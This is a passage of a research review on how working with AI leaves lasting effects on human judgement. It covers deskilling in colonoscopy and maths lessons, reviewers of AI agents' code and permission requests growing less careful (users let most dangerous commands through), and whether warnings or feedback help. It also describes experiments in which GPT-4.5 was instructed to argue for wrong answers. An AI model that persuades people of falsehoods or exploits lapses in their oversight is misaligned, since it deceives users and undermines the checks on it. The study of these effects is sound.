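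How long an AI's effect on a perceptual judgement lasts may be better measured in cases judged than in days. In the face task of *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who worked alone lost their small initial lean towards "more sad" after the first 30 trials, in a single session. A radiologist might judge more cases than that in a morning. If judging cases without the AI gradually restores a person's own threshold, a busy week could undo an error that would remain after a month's holiday. If people get no outcome feedback and apply the wrong threshold to every case, that week could strengthen the error. To find out which happens, researchers would need to test people after different numbers of cases as well as different numbers of days.

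Almost all of these follow-ups measured the effects that remained after one short period of contact with an AI. People who use an AI at work often return to it the next day, so the effects have little time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test repeated conversations, because each one might renew or add to the effect of the last.

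## Lost skill and weaker checking after long use

An AI can leave people worse at catching mistakes even if they copy none of its errors. People who stop practising a task may lose the ability to do it and to recognise mistakes in it, and people who have found nothing wrong for weeks may stop checking. These problems need different remedies, such as practice for lost skill and reminders for people who have stopped checking.

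### Telling lost skill, weaker checking and copied errors apart

A reviewer's chance of catching an error is roughly the product of two others:

chance of catching it = chance of looking properly × chance of recognising it when looking

Suppose a reviewer carefully checks 90% of cases and recognises 80% of the errors in them, and so catches 72% of all errors. If they start checking only half the cases, they will catch 40%. If they still check 90% but recognise only 44% of the errors, they will also catch about 40%. A manager can't tell from the results alone which has happened, but can ask the reviewer to examine a few cases closely. A reviewer who had only been checking fewer cases should recognise 80% of the errors in them.

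Lost skill lowers the chance of recognition on every kind of case, whereas a copied error lowers only that chance, and only on the kind of case the AI gets wrong. On those cases, people err in the same direction as the AI.

This difference is harder to see while people are still using the AI. Someone who approves everything unread will make all the AI's mistakes, in the same direction, without having learned anything from it. The direction of the errors is also little help when the job is to find something, because a worse searcher mostly makes one kind of mistake, missing things.

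### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancerous. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. After that, whether a doctor had the AI depended on the date of the examination. According to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction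 to 22.4% of 648 after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% range 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, and no group of doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed during those six months could have caused the drop. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible causes. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. If higher-risk patients tended to get the AI, detection without it would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

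Women made up 62% of the earlier patients and 55% of the later ones. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate slightly rather than lowered it. After adjustment for sex, age and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once the centres had started using AI.

The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the decline was unexpectedly stronger in centres that started with higher detection rates, which they take as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. But chance would produce the same pattern, since a centre that had an unusually good three months would tend to do worse in the next three.

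Even if AI caused the drop, it may not have reduced the doctors' ability to recognise an adenoma. Zhou notes that the study didn't report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Shorter inspections would suggest weaker checking, while inspections that took as long but found less would suggest poorer searching or recognition. Zhou also cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when an AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less widely without them, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

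In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
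| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement comes from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven, all with low detection rates from the start, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, so they lowered the group's rate less. If every doctor had kept the rate they had before using AI, the group's rate for that phase would have been 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.3% observed.

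The results for experienced doctors don't clearly contradict the Polish study. The 95% range for their odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so their detection rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%. A rough test of the difference between the two studies' odds ratios gives p ≈ 0.07, although the studies counted different things. The AI also didn't help Norway's experienced doctors find more polyps while it was on, and people who get little from a tool may not come to rely on it.

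The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the AI and had more reason to rely on it. But on average they had about 17 months more practice in the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to offset a loss.

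None of these studies randomly assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials and finds that AI helps trainees and less experienced endoscopists while they are using it. It recommends that future research prioritise how well they perform without AI after training with it.

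### Learning less in mathematics lessons

An AI could keep school pupils from learning skills in the first place, which Greengrass calls "never-skilling". Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in 44 high-school mathematics classrooms. Students in 13 classrooms practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, those in 14 with a version designed as a tutor, and those in the other 17 without AI. Minutes later, everyone took an exam on similar problems without AI.

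The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 13.7 points out of 100, and the tutor raised them by 36.1. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 points lower than the control group, a difference the published analysis found to be statistically significant. Students who had used the tutor scored 0.4 points lower than the control group.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and could no longer detect that loss. The original researchers had assigned whole classrooms to each group, and students in the same classroom share a teacher and many other conditions. The effective sample size is therefore much closer to the 44 classrooms than to the 2,848 student-session results. The published analysis allowed for this, but with a method that can overstate the evidence when there are few classrooms and the groups are uneven. It also adjusted for differences between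 teachers, but six of the 13 ordinary-chatbot classrooms had teachers with no classroom in another group for comparison.

With methods suited to small numbers of classrooms, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the exam runs from a loss of 0.124 to a gain of 0.015 (p ≈ 0.11). Without the adjustment for teachers, the estimated loss shrinks to 0.020. So the trial doesn't establish that the ordinary chatbot harmed learning, though a loss of 12 marks in 100 is still consistent with the results.

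The evidence on the tutor is firmer. Students did far better with the tutor during practice, but the reanalysis rules out a benefit of more than about 3 marks in 100 on the exam. Doing well with an AI is therefore poor evidence that a person can do well alone.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues ran a third experiment, on reading comprehension, after their two on fractions. They randomly assigned people to answer five questions with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then gave everyone three more questions without it. Among the 168 people who passed an attention check and an easy question at the start, those who had used the AI got 76% of the last three questions right and the control group got 89%, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

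The session took about 13 minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose the ability to read. Liu and colleagues think the AI made people less persistent. They counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The AI group skipped 8% of the last three questions, compared with 1% in the control group.

Skipping explains only part of the gap. Among the questions people attempted, the AI group answered about 83% correctly and the control group about 90%, so a little over half of the 13-point gap remains. By the same calculation, about two-thirds of the gap remains in the two fraction experiments. The AI group may also have tried less hard on the questions they answered, or missed the practice the control group got from working alone, but these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

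How people use an AI may matter too. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% among people who had asked for hints and 77% in the control group. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who mainly asked for answers may already have been less willing to work at the problems.

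### Detecting false news over four weeks

In the experiment described in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 67 people attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that had been accurate on those items in testing, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 percentage points between the first session and the last.

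Accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fake items but hardly changed on real ones. People had become worse at telling the two apart. A higher threshold for calling something fake alone wouldn't explain this, because it would have made people more accurate on real items. The decline resembles a copied error because it goes in one direction, but the AI had no known tendency to call fake items real.

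It is less clear that AI caused the decline, because the study had no control group. The decline could also have come from growing boredom, or from harder fakes, since the items differed between sessions.

People also judged some items at the start of each session, before using the AI. Accuracy on these items fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. The researchers infer that people partly recovered between sessions and that the larger drop came from tiredness or short-term reliance on the AI. That is plausible, but the 95% range for the smaller drop extends to 15.3 points, the size of the larger drop, so the study can't show that the two drops differed.

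### Effort and attitudes when checking an AI

In a randomised experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. People had to say whether each figure was right, and half of them also had to enter the correct figure whenever they said it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, says that people in this experiment corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

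Those who had to enter a figure accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but there was no difference after a statistical model adjusted for people's characteristics. So the extra work made people accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, which would do most harm where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

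Beck and colleagues found that people who liked AI less caught more of its errors. Something else about these people may have been the cause, since their attitudes were not randomly assigned. The researchers measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants had taken.

Checking more carefully would help little with errors that people don't know how to recognise. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but 31% of mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions.

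If weaker checking comes from a lack of effort, higher stakes should help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance to win a bonus for accuracy, which made no clear difference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that stakes helped somewhat when people won or lost 10 cents on every answer. With access to an AI that was nearly always wrong, people got 10% of film questions right without stakes and 17% with them. People without the AI did much better, at 28% and 33%. Low motivation apparently accounts for some of the reliance on bad advice, but most of the reliance remained when a few cents were at stake.

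Both studies tested people in a single short session, so the results don't show whether checking gets worse over time. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they checked the other seven.

### Code reviewers over several months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Over about seven months, the reviewers made 11,429 decisions on public projects, each to approve a proposed code change, comment on it or ask for revisions.

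Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. From the earlier half to the later, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, from about 1.0 per review in their first tenth of reviews to 0.8 in their last tenth.

The agents may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out that explanation. They give three reasons to think that reviewers had become less careful, but none is decisive.

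Approval of human-written code fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the same pattern would appear if only the AI's code had improved.

Yu and colleagues also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the date. If better agents had caused the rise, approval should have risen for all reviewers at the same time. However, each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

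The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that people who had reasonably come to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely as before. But comments are only an indirect measure of inspection. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and approving a change usually takes less explanation than asking for a revision.

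Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. Some of the 28% may have learned what to look for in AI-written code, but their approval rates could also have fallen because the agent did worse on their projects. To distinguish weaker checking from better code, researchers could plant known faults and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them over time.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

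Anthropic ran a test of this kind on people using its coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and the company suspects that many do so reflexively. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if 99% of the commands were harmless.

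According to Hyrax, a website that reported on the test, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic filter blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is close to the 3% of all requests that users turn down in everyday use, so by then people may have barely been distinguishing dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

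Anthropic published these figures while arguing for its filter, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The later commands may also have been harder to recognise as dangerous, unless the test put them in random order. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is the most direct evidence that people check an AI less carefully the more they have already approved.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners similarly said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped reviews when short of time. They also considered what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. Some of the decline in checking may therefore be a sensible way to save effort on low-risk actions, although the people in Anthropic's test let most of the dangerous commands through too.

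Experience may improve other kinds of checking. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share rises steadily with experience. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

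That would be a better use of their attention, but interrupting more often doesn't necessarily mean catching more mistakes. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, or because they don't stop the agent at each step, so it goes further in the wrong direction. People who dislike the agent may also give up early, which would make experienced users a different group of people from new users.

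### Whether people recover

Most of these studies did not test whether people recover. The table covers the ones that compared people with and without past AI use, or tracked people as they used AI more.

| Evidence | Design | What declined | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Observational | Adenomas found without AI | Not measured |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Same doctors before and after, not randomised | Nothing detectable | No loss to recover from |
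| Bastani and colleagues | Randomised by classroom | Exam marks, but not detectable on reanalysis | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Randomised | Correct answers and, in two of three experiments, persistence | Not measured |
| *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* | Same people over time, no control group | Detection of fake news | Suggested by results at the start of later sessions |
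| Yu and colleagues | Observational | Comments and requests for changes | Not measured |
| Anthropic's test, as Hyrax reports it | Earlier and later requests compared | Dangerous commands blocked | Not measured |

The randomised studies tested people within minutes, and the studies that lasted for weeks or months were not randomised. So no study here shows that long use of an AI causes a lasting loss of ability.

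Some signs suggest that the decline is short-lived. In the news experiment, it was smaller at the start of a session than just after people had used the AI. In colonoscopy, it appeared while doctors were still using AI on other patients, but not in the trial that removed the AI.

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, another colonoscopy study, found a decline that seems to reset overnight. It covered 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day, so general tiredness doesn't explain the drop. Doctors may have paid less attention to the AI's alerts as the day went on, until it no longer helped them. Since the figures combine many working days, the AI's benefit must usually have returned by the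 next morning, and a lost skill would be unlikely to return that quickly.

Pedersen and colleagues' data could provide a further test. The experienced doctors each did between 47 and 260 examinations after the AI was removed, and the published results combine them all. If their detection rate dipped in the first 20 or so examinations and then recovered, the dip would barely show in the average. Comparing the early examinations with the later ones would show whether the rate fell when the AI was removed and, if so, how many examinations the doctors needed to recover.

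## Whether warnings and feedback prevent carryover

The easiest way to protect people from an AI's errors is to warn them beforehand that it makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in their three 2026 experiments, using the tissue task. Telling people the right answers as they work takes more effort, and researchers have mostly tested it while the AI was still giving advice.

### What the warnings said

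In Experiment 1, 175 university students read that the AI "offers recommendations to help doctors to classify tissue samples". One group read nothing more. Another also read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and a third group that 80% of them are correct. Both statements imply an error rate of 20%, slightly above the AI's actual rate of 16.7%.

Experiments 2 and 3 used a general warning and recruited participants through Prolific. Everyone read that recommendations from AI systems can help to reduce human error. The warned group then read that these systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The unwarned group had therefore read only a sentence in favour of AI, which may have made them trust it more than people who had read nothing. Experiment 3 added a control group that read the warning but worked without AI throughout.

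The table gives the share of critical samples that each group got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two conditions.

| Experiment | Group | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warned | 17% | 13.5% |
| 2 | Unwarned | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Unwarned | 35% | 24% |
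| 3 | Control (no AI) | 4% | 6% |

### Whether warned people kept fewer errors

Warned people made fewer errors after the AI was switched off in all three experiments, but the strength of the evidence varies.

In Experiment 1, the published test found no significant difference among the three groups in the unaided phase (p = 0.129). Vicente and Matute had predicted that the "20% wrong" group would do better than the group with no information, so it is fair to compare those two directly. The published averages and standard deviations give p ≈ 0.02 for that comparison. But this calculation, unlike the published test, does not adjust for which colour meant "positive", so the result is fragile.

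Experiment 1 doesn't establish Vicente and Matute's further conclusion that stating an AI's error rate protects people better than stating its accuracy. While the AI was on, the group told it was "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group with no information, and the group told it was "80% correct" did not. But the two informed groups never differed significantly from each other, and a rough test of their error rates without the AI (7% and 13%) gives p ≈ 0.2.

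Experiment 2 provides the best evidence that warnings help. When working without the AI, the warned group had half the error rate of the unwarned group (p ≈ 0.002 by a rough test).

The results of Experiment 3 are harder to interpret. Once everyone was working alone, the unwarned group differed significantly from the control group, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this to mean that the warning reduced carryover. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, and its error rate of 15% was exactly halfway between the other two. The same reasoning could equally show that the warning had failed.

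The p-value for the difference between the warned group and the control group is 0.485 after a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the groups look much more alike than they were. The size of the correction matches one for all 36 pairs that can be formed from three groups and three blocks of samples, and most of those pairs are irrelevant to this question. Without the correction, the warned group differs from both the control group and the unwarned group with p ≈ 0.04. The simplest reading is that the warning removed about half of the carryover.

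The share retained was also lower in the warned group, at (15 − 6) / (32 − 4), or 32%, than in the unwarned group, at 58%. But the rough 95% ranges are 5% to 59% for the warned group and 28% to 88% for the unwarned group, so Experiment 3 alone can't show that the two shares really differ.

Experiments 2 and 3 used the same warning and task, so combining them gives a better estimate. On average, the warning reduced unaided errors by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% range of 5 to 18. If the control group's error rate of 6% applies to both experiments, unwarned people made about 20 extra errors per hundred critical samples, and warned people made about 8. The warning was a single sentence that people read once, and it seems to have prevented more than half of the carryover, at least for the few minutes that the experiments lasted.

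It is less clear how the warning worked. In Experiment 2, it made people less likely to follow the wrong labels while the AI was on. It also raised the share who said they had noticed errors from 82% to 93%, which suggests that it prompted more people to check. In Experiment 3, the warning hardly changed how often people followed the wrong labels, and only slightly more of the warned group said they had noticed errors (85% against 81%). Yet the warned group made fewer errors later. Perhaps they went along with the AI while it was there but were more willing to drop its rule once they were alone. The difference between the two experiments could also be due to chance.

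A warning may also work better against some mistakes than others. In Experiment 1, people made more errors when the AI wrongly called healthy patients ill (false positives) than when it missed the disease (false negatives), possibly because a missed disease seemed worse. In Experiment 2, unwarned people later misjudged 31% of the critical samples if the AI had given false positives and 24% if it had given false negatives. Warned people misjudged 14% and 13%. The warning appeared to help more with false positives, which people were more willing to accept, but this pattern was not statistically significant, and Experiment 3 found no reliable difference between the two kinds of mistake.

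### Samples the AI had never labelled

Warnings did not significantly reduce generalisation in either experiment. In Experiment 1, the "20% wrong" group put 45% of the 50/50 samples in the AI's category, compared with 54% for the group with no information. In Experiment 2, the figures were 59% with the warning and 66% without it.

Warnings may still have an effect on these samples. The combined difference is about 8 points, with a 95% range from just below zero to 17, so the warning could have helped as much here as it did on the critical samples. If people keep the error as a shifted decision threshold, a warning that moves the threshold back should change their answers to both kinds of sample. In Experiment 3, people who had used the AI put more of the 50/50 samples in its category than the control group did, but Vicente and Matute don't report a direct comparison between warned and unwarned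 people. For now, it's unsafe to assume that a warning protects people on unfamiliar cases.

### Telling people the right answers

A general warning does not identify which advice is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people could work out for themselves that an AI was unreliable. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

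In Experiment 1, students learned the right answer after each conversation, and in Experiment 2 they never did. In both, the fifth question was one they were unsure about. In Experiment 3, 420 students were randomly assigned to see the right answers or not, and the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some of these students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer. The table shows how many students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

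| Experiment | Answers shown: AI had been right | Answers shown: AI had been wrong | Not shown: AI had been right | Not shown: AI had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, conversation | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Students who never saw the right answers trusted an AI that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had been right four times. In Experiments 1 and 2, the instructions told everyone that the advisor "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. That warning evidently wasn't enough for people to tell a good AI from a bad one. Because every student received the warning, the experiments can't show whether they would have trusted the AI even more without it.

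The students had some ability to spot false claims. Across Experiments 1 and 2, in a first conversation about a question they felt sure of, 84% gave way when the AI argued for the truth, compared with 57% when it argued for a falsehood. But without feedback, rejecting a bad answer didn't make them more cautious about the next one.

Feedback didn't make people fully cautious either. In Experiment 1, even students who had just seen the AI proved wrong four times chose its answer 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

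Because the AI took part in every round, these experiments measured how much people relied on it, not whether they kept its errors afterwards. Their task was also easier than the tissue task, because people can ignore an AI that is always wrong, whereas someone using the tissue AI has to learn which kind of sample it gets wrong. Feedback after each sample would show them which kind, so it might work even better in the tissue task, but none of the tissue experiments provided it during the main task.

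The timing of feedback probably matters. In the 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute gave feedback during the first six practice samples, including one of the kind the AI would later mislabel. Participants therefore learned the right answer for such a sample before they used the AI, but many still adopted its error. Knowing how to do the task beforehand was not enough to prevent this, and neither was working unaided first.

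Feedback also has to reveal whether the advice was right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute showed outcomes to physicians, but the physicians couldn't tell from a single patient's recovery whether the AI's label was wrong.

One experiment combined feedback with a later unaided test. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) gave 289 medical students a simulated diagnostic task. One group saw an AI's advice, another also saw how confident the AI was, and a third learned after every case whether they and the AI had been right. All the students then judged 70 cases without the AI. Thirty cases depended on a hidden sign of disease, and the other 40 on criteria the students already knew. The table shows the share of cases they got right, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report it.

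| Cases | Advice only | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sign (30) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Known criteria (40) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All (70) | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

On the hidden-sign cases, the feedback group outperformed the advice-only group by 7.8 points (95% range 0.5 to 15.1) and the confidence group by 9.6 points (3.1 to 16.1). Cabitza and Vicente see this as evidence that the students learned the sign.

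But the right answer to every hidden-sign case was "positive", so the feedback group may only have become more likely to say "positive". That would also help explain why the group did worse on the known-criteria cases. Over all 70 cases, feedback added less than one correct answer per student. The students' responses are public, and counting how often each group wrongly said "positive" on the other 40 cases would help show whether this happened.

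Another weakness of the study is that it assigned students to groups by birth month rather than at random. It also tested whether people learn something useful from an AI, so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about whether feedback stops them from keeping the AI's mistakes.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a popular suggestion. It could help because it makes them look at the case and gives them a judgement of their own to compare with the advice. If carryover came mainly from inattention or from repeating answers copied from the AI, answering first should reduce it. It would help less if carryover came from a threshold people had learned from the AI, because they would still see the AI's answer afterwards and could learn from it.

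In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people always answered first, but their first answers still drifted towards the AI's over the session. Jones and colleagues' students also answered every question before hearing from the AI. In Experiment 3, their answer to the fifth question was correct, and they were 95% confident in it on average. Without feedback, 48% of them still abandoned that answer after hearing from an AI that had been wrong every time.

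The one-line hint, which is more like a label in the tissue task, changed only 16% of answers under the same conditions. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect people more from a bare label than from an argument. But neither project had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much answering first protects people. An easy way to test this would be to have half the participants in the tissue task answer before each label appeared, then put everyone through the usual unaided phase.

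### Hiding the advice on some cases

An employer could also hide the AI's advice on some cases so that people keep making their own judgements. This might preserve skill, but it seems unlikely to correct a copied error unless people also learn the right answers. Someone who applies the wrong threshold to a case without advice is practising that error. In Experiment 3 of the 2023 study, errors did not fall significantly over the 40 samples that people judged unaided.

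Telling people the right answers to cases where the AI's label was hidden should help, but it could take a long time if those cases are chosen at random. Hiding the tissue AI's label on 10% of 60 samples would give people six to judge unaided, and on average only one would be of the kind the AI got wrong. An employer who knew where the AI went wrong could choose more of those cases, but could also correct the AI or tell people about the error directly.

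### Explaining the advice

Vicente and Matute describe mixed evidence on whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Some studies find that explanations reduce overreliance, and others find that they increase it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. This research is mainly about decisions people make while they have the AI's help.

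The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests why the results conflict. In the first four rounds without feedback, when the AI disagreed with them, students adopted its answer this often:

| AI's answer | One-line hint | Conversation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 25% | 81% | 56 points |
| False | 32% | 48% | 16 points |

Arguments made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, but much more so when it was right. An AI that is usually right could therefore do more good than harm by explaining its answers. But explanations can do harm when the AI is wrong and people already have the right answer. On the fifth question, where this was always the case, the AI persuaded over 42% of students in conversation and 17% with a hint, averaged over the groups with and without feedback. If an argument also leaves people with a reason to believe the wrong answer, its effect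 could last longer than that of a bare label, but these experiments didn't test that.

### The cost of a warning

People can also retain what they learn from an AI's correct answers, so a warning that makes them ignore the AI could do harm. He, Li and Puranam (2025) ran a field experiment in which 336 medical students diagnosed lung cancer, with AI available during training, the task, both or neither. Training with AI improved their diagnoses whether or not they had AI during the task. Students who ignored the AI because of a warning might have missed some of that benefit.

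Warnings can also reduce trust in an AI that doesn't have the problem they describe. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

The tissue experiments show little sign that warnings made people lose the benefit of correct advice. In Experiment 3, the AI correctly labelled the 40/60 samples, which were about as hard as the critical ones. With the AI on, the control group got 13% of them wrong, the warned group 5% and the unwarned group 3%. After the AI was switched off, the figures were 13%, 8% and 6%. Warned people seem to have kept most of the benefit of the correct labels. But people could do the task well without advice, so rejecting a correct label would rarely have led to a mistake.

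Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a warning prevents 12 errors per hundred critical cases, and one case in six is critical, it prevents two errors per hundred cases overall. It would do more harm than good if it also raised the error rate on the remaining cases by more than 2.4 percentage points. For an AI that is wrong about one case in fifty, an increase of a quarter of a point would cancel the benefit, assuming that all errors are equally serious. The same warning could therefore reduce errors among people who use a mediocre AI but increase them among people who use an excellent one. Vicente and Matute recommend matching warnings to an AI's actual accuracy, which requires measuring that accuracy on the kinds of cases people will see.

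## Whether reviewers exposed to an AI can still check it independently

A person checking an AI's work is useful only if they correctly judge cases that the AI gets wrong, and their overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often they do. Suppose an AI judges 6,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong, all of one kind, and two reviewers each make 300 mistakes on the same 6,000 cases. The first reviewer's mistakes are spread evenly across all the cases, so about 50 coincide with the AI's errors and the reviewer catches the other 950. The second reviewer's mistakes are all on cases the AI got wrong, so 300 of the AI's errors get through.

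Carryover concentrates people's mistakes in one kind of case. Medical students who had used the AI later misjudged 26% of the critical tissue samples and almost none of the others. If one sample in six were critical, they would be right about 96% of the time, and an employer who tested them on a random mix of samples would probably be satisfied.

### Two reviewers

The same 26% rate, with the 1% that Vicente and colleagues found in the control group, can illustrate how much exposure might weaken a double check. Take 1,000 critical cases, all of which the AI has got wrong. Two reviewers look at each one separately, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their chances of missing it are m₁ and m₂, then

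errors that get through = 1,000 × m₁ × m₂

Two unexposed reviewers, who have never seen the AI's advice on cases of that kind, would let through about 0.1 errors (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). One unexposed and one exposed reviewer would let through 2.6, and two exposed reviewers about 68.

Multiplying the rates assumes that, on cases of this kind, a miss by one reviewer doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. But some cases are harder than others, so two reviewers will tend to miss the same ones. The table shows how much this matters.

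| Reviewers | Misses unrelated | Misses slightly related (correlation 0.1) | Misses overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unexposed | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| One of each | 2.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Two exposed | 68 | 87 | 260 |

The advantage of an unexposed second reviewer over an exposed one depends heavily on this assumption. It also depends on the 1% rate, which comes from only about two mistakes in 215 answers. But at these rates, a pair with at least one unexposed reviewer would miss at most 10 errors, because that reviewer alone would miss only 10.

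The figure of 68 is an average over many possible pairs. If a quarter of exposed people had adopted the AI's rule completely and the rest had dropped it, both reviewers would have adopted it in about one pair in sixteen. Those pairs would approve all 1,000 errors, while every other pair would approve ten at most.

The calculation also assumes that an error is corrected if either reviewer catches it. If the AI's answer counted as a vote and the majority decided, both reviewers would have to catch the error. Two unexposed reviewers would then let through 20 errors, a pair with one exposed and one unexposed reviewer would let through 267, and two exposed reviewers would let through 452. A single unexposed reviewer with the final say would let through fewer errors than any of these pairs.

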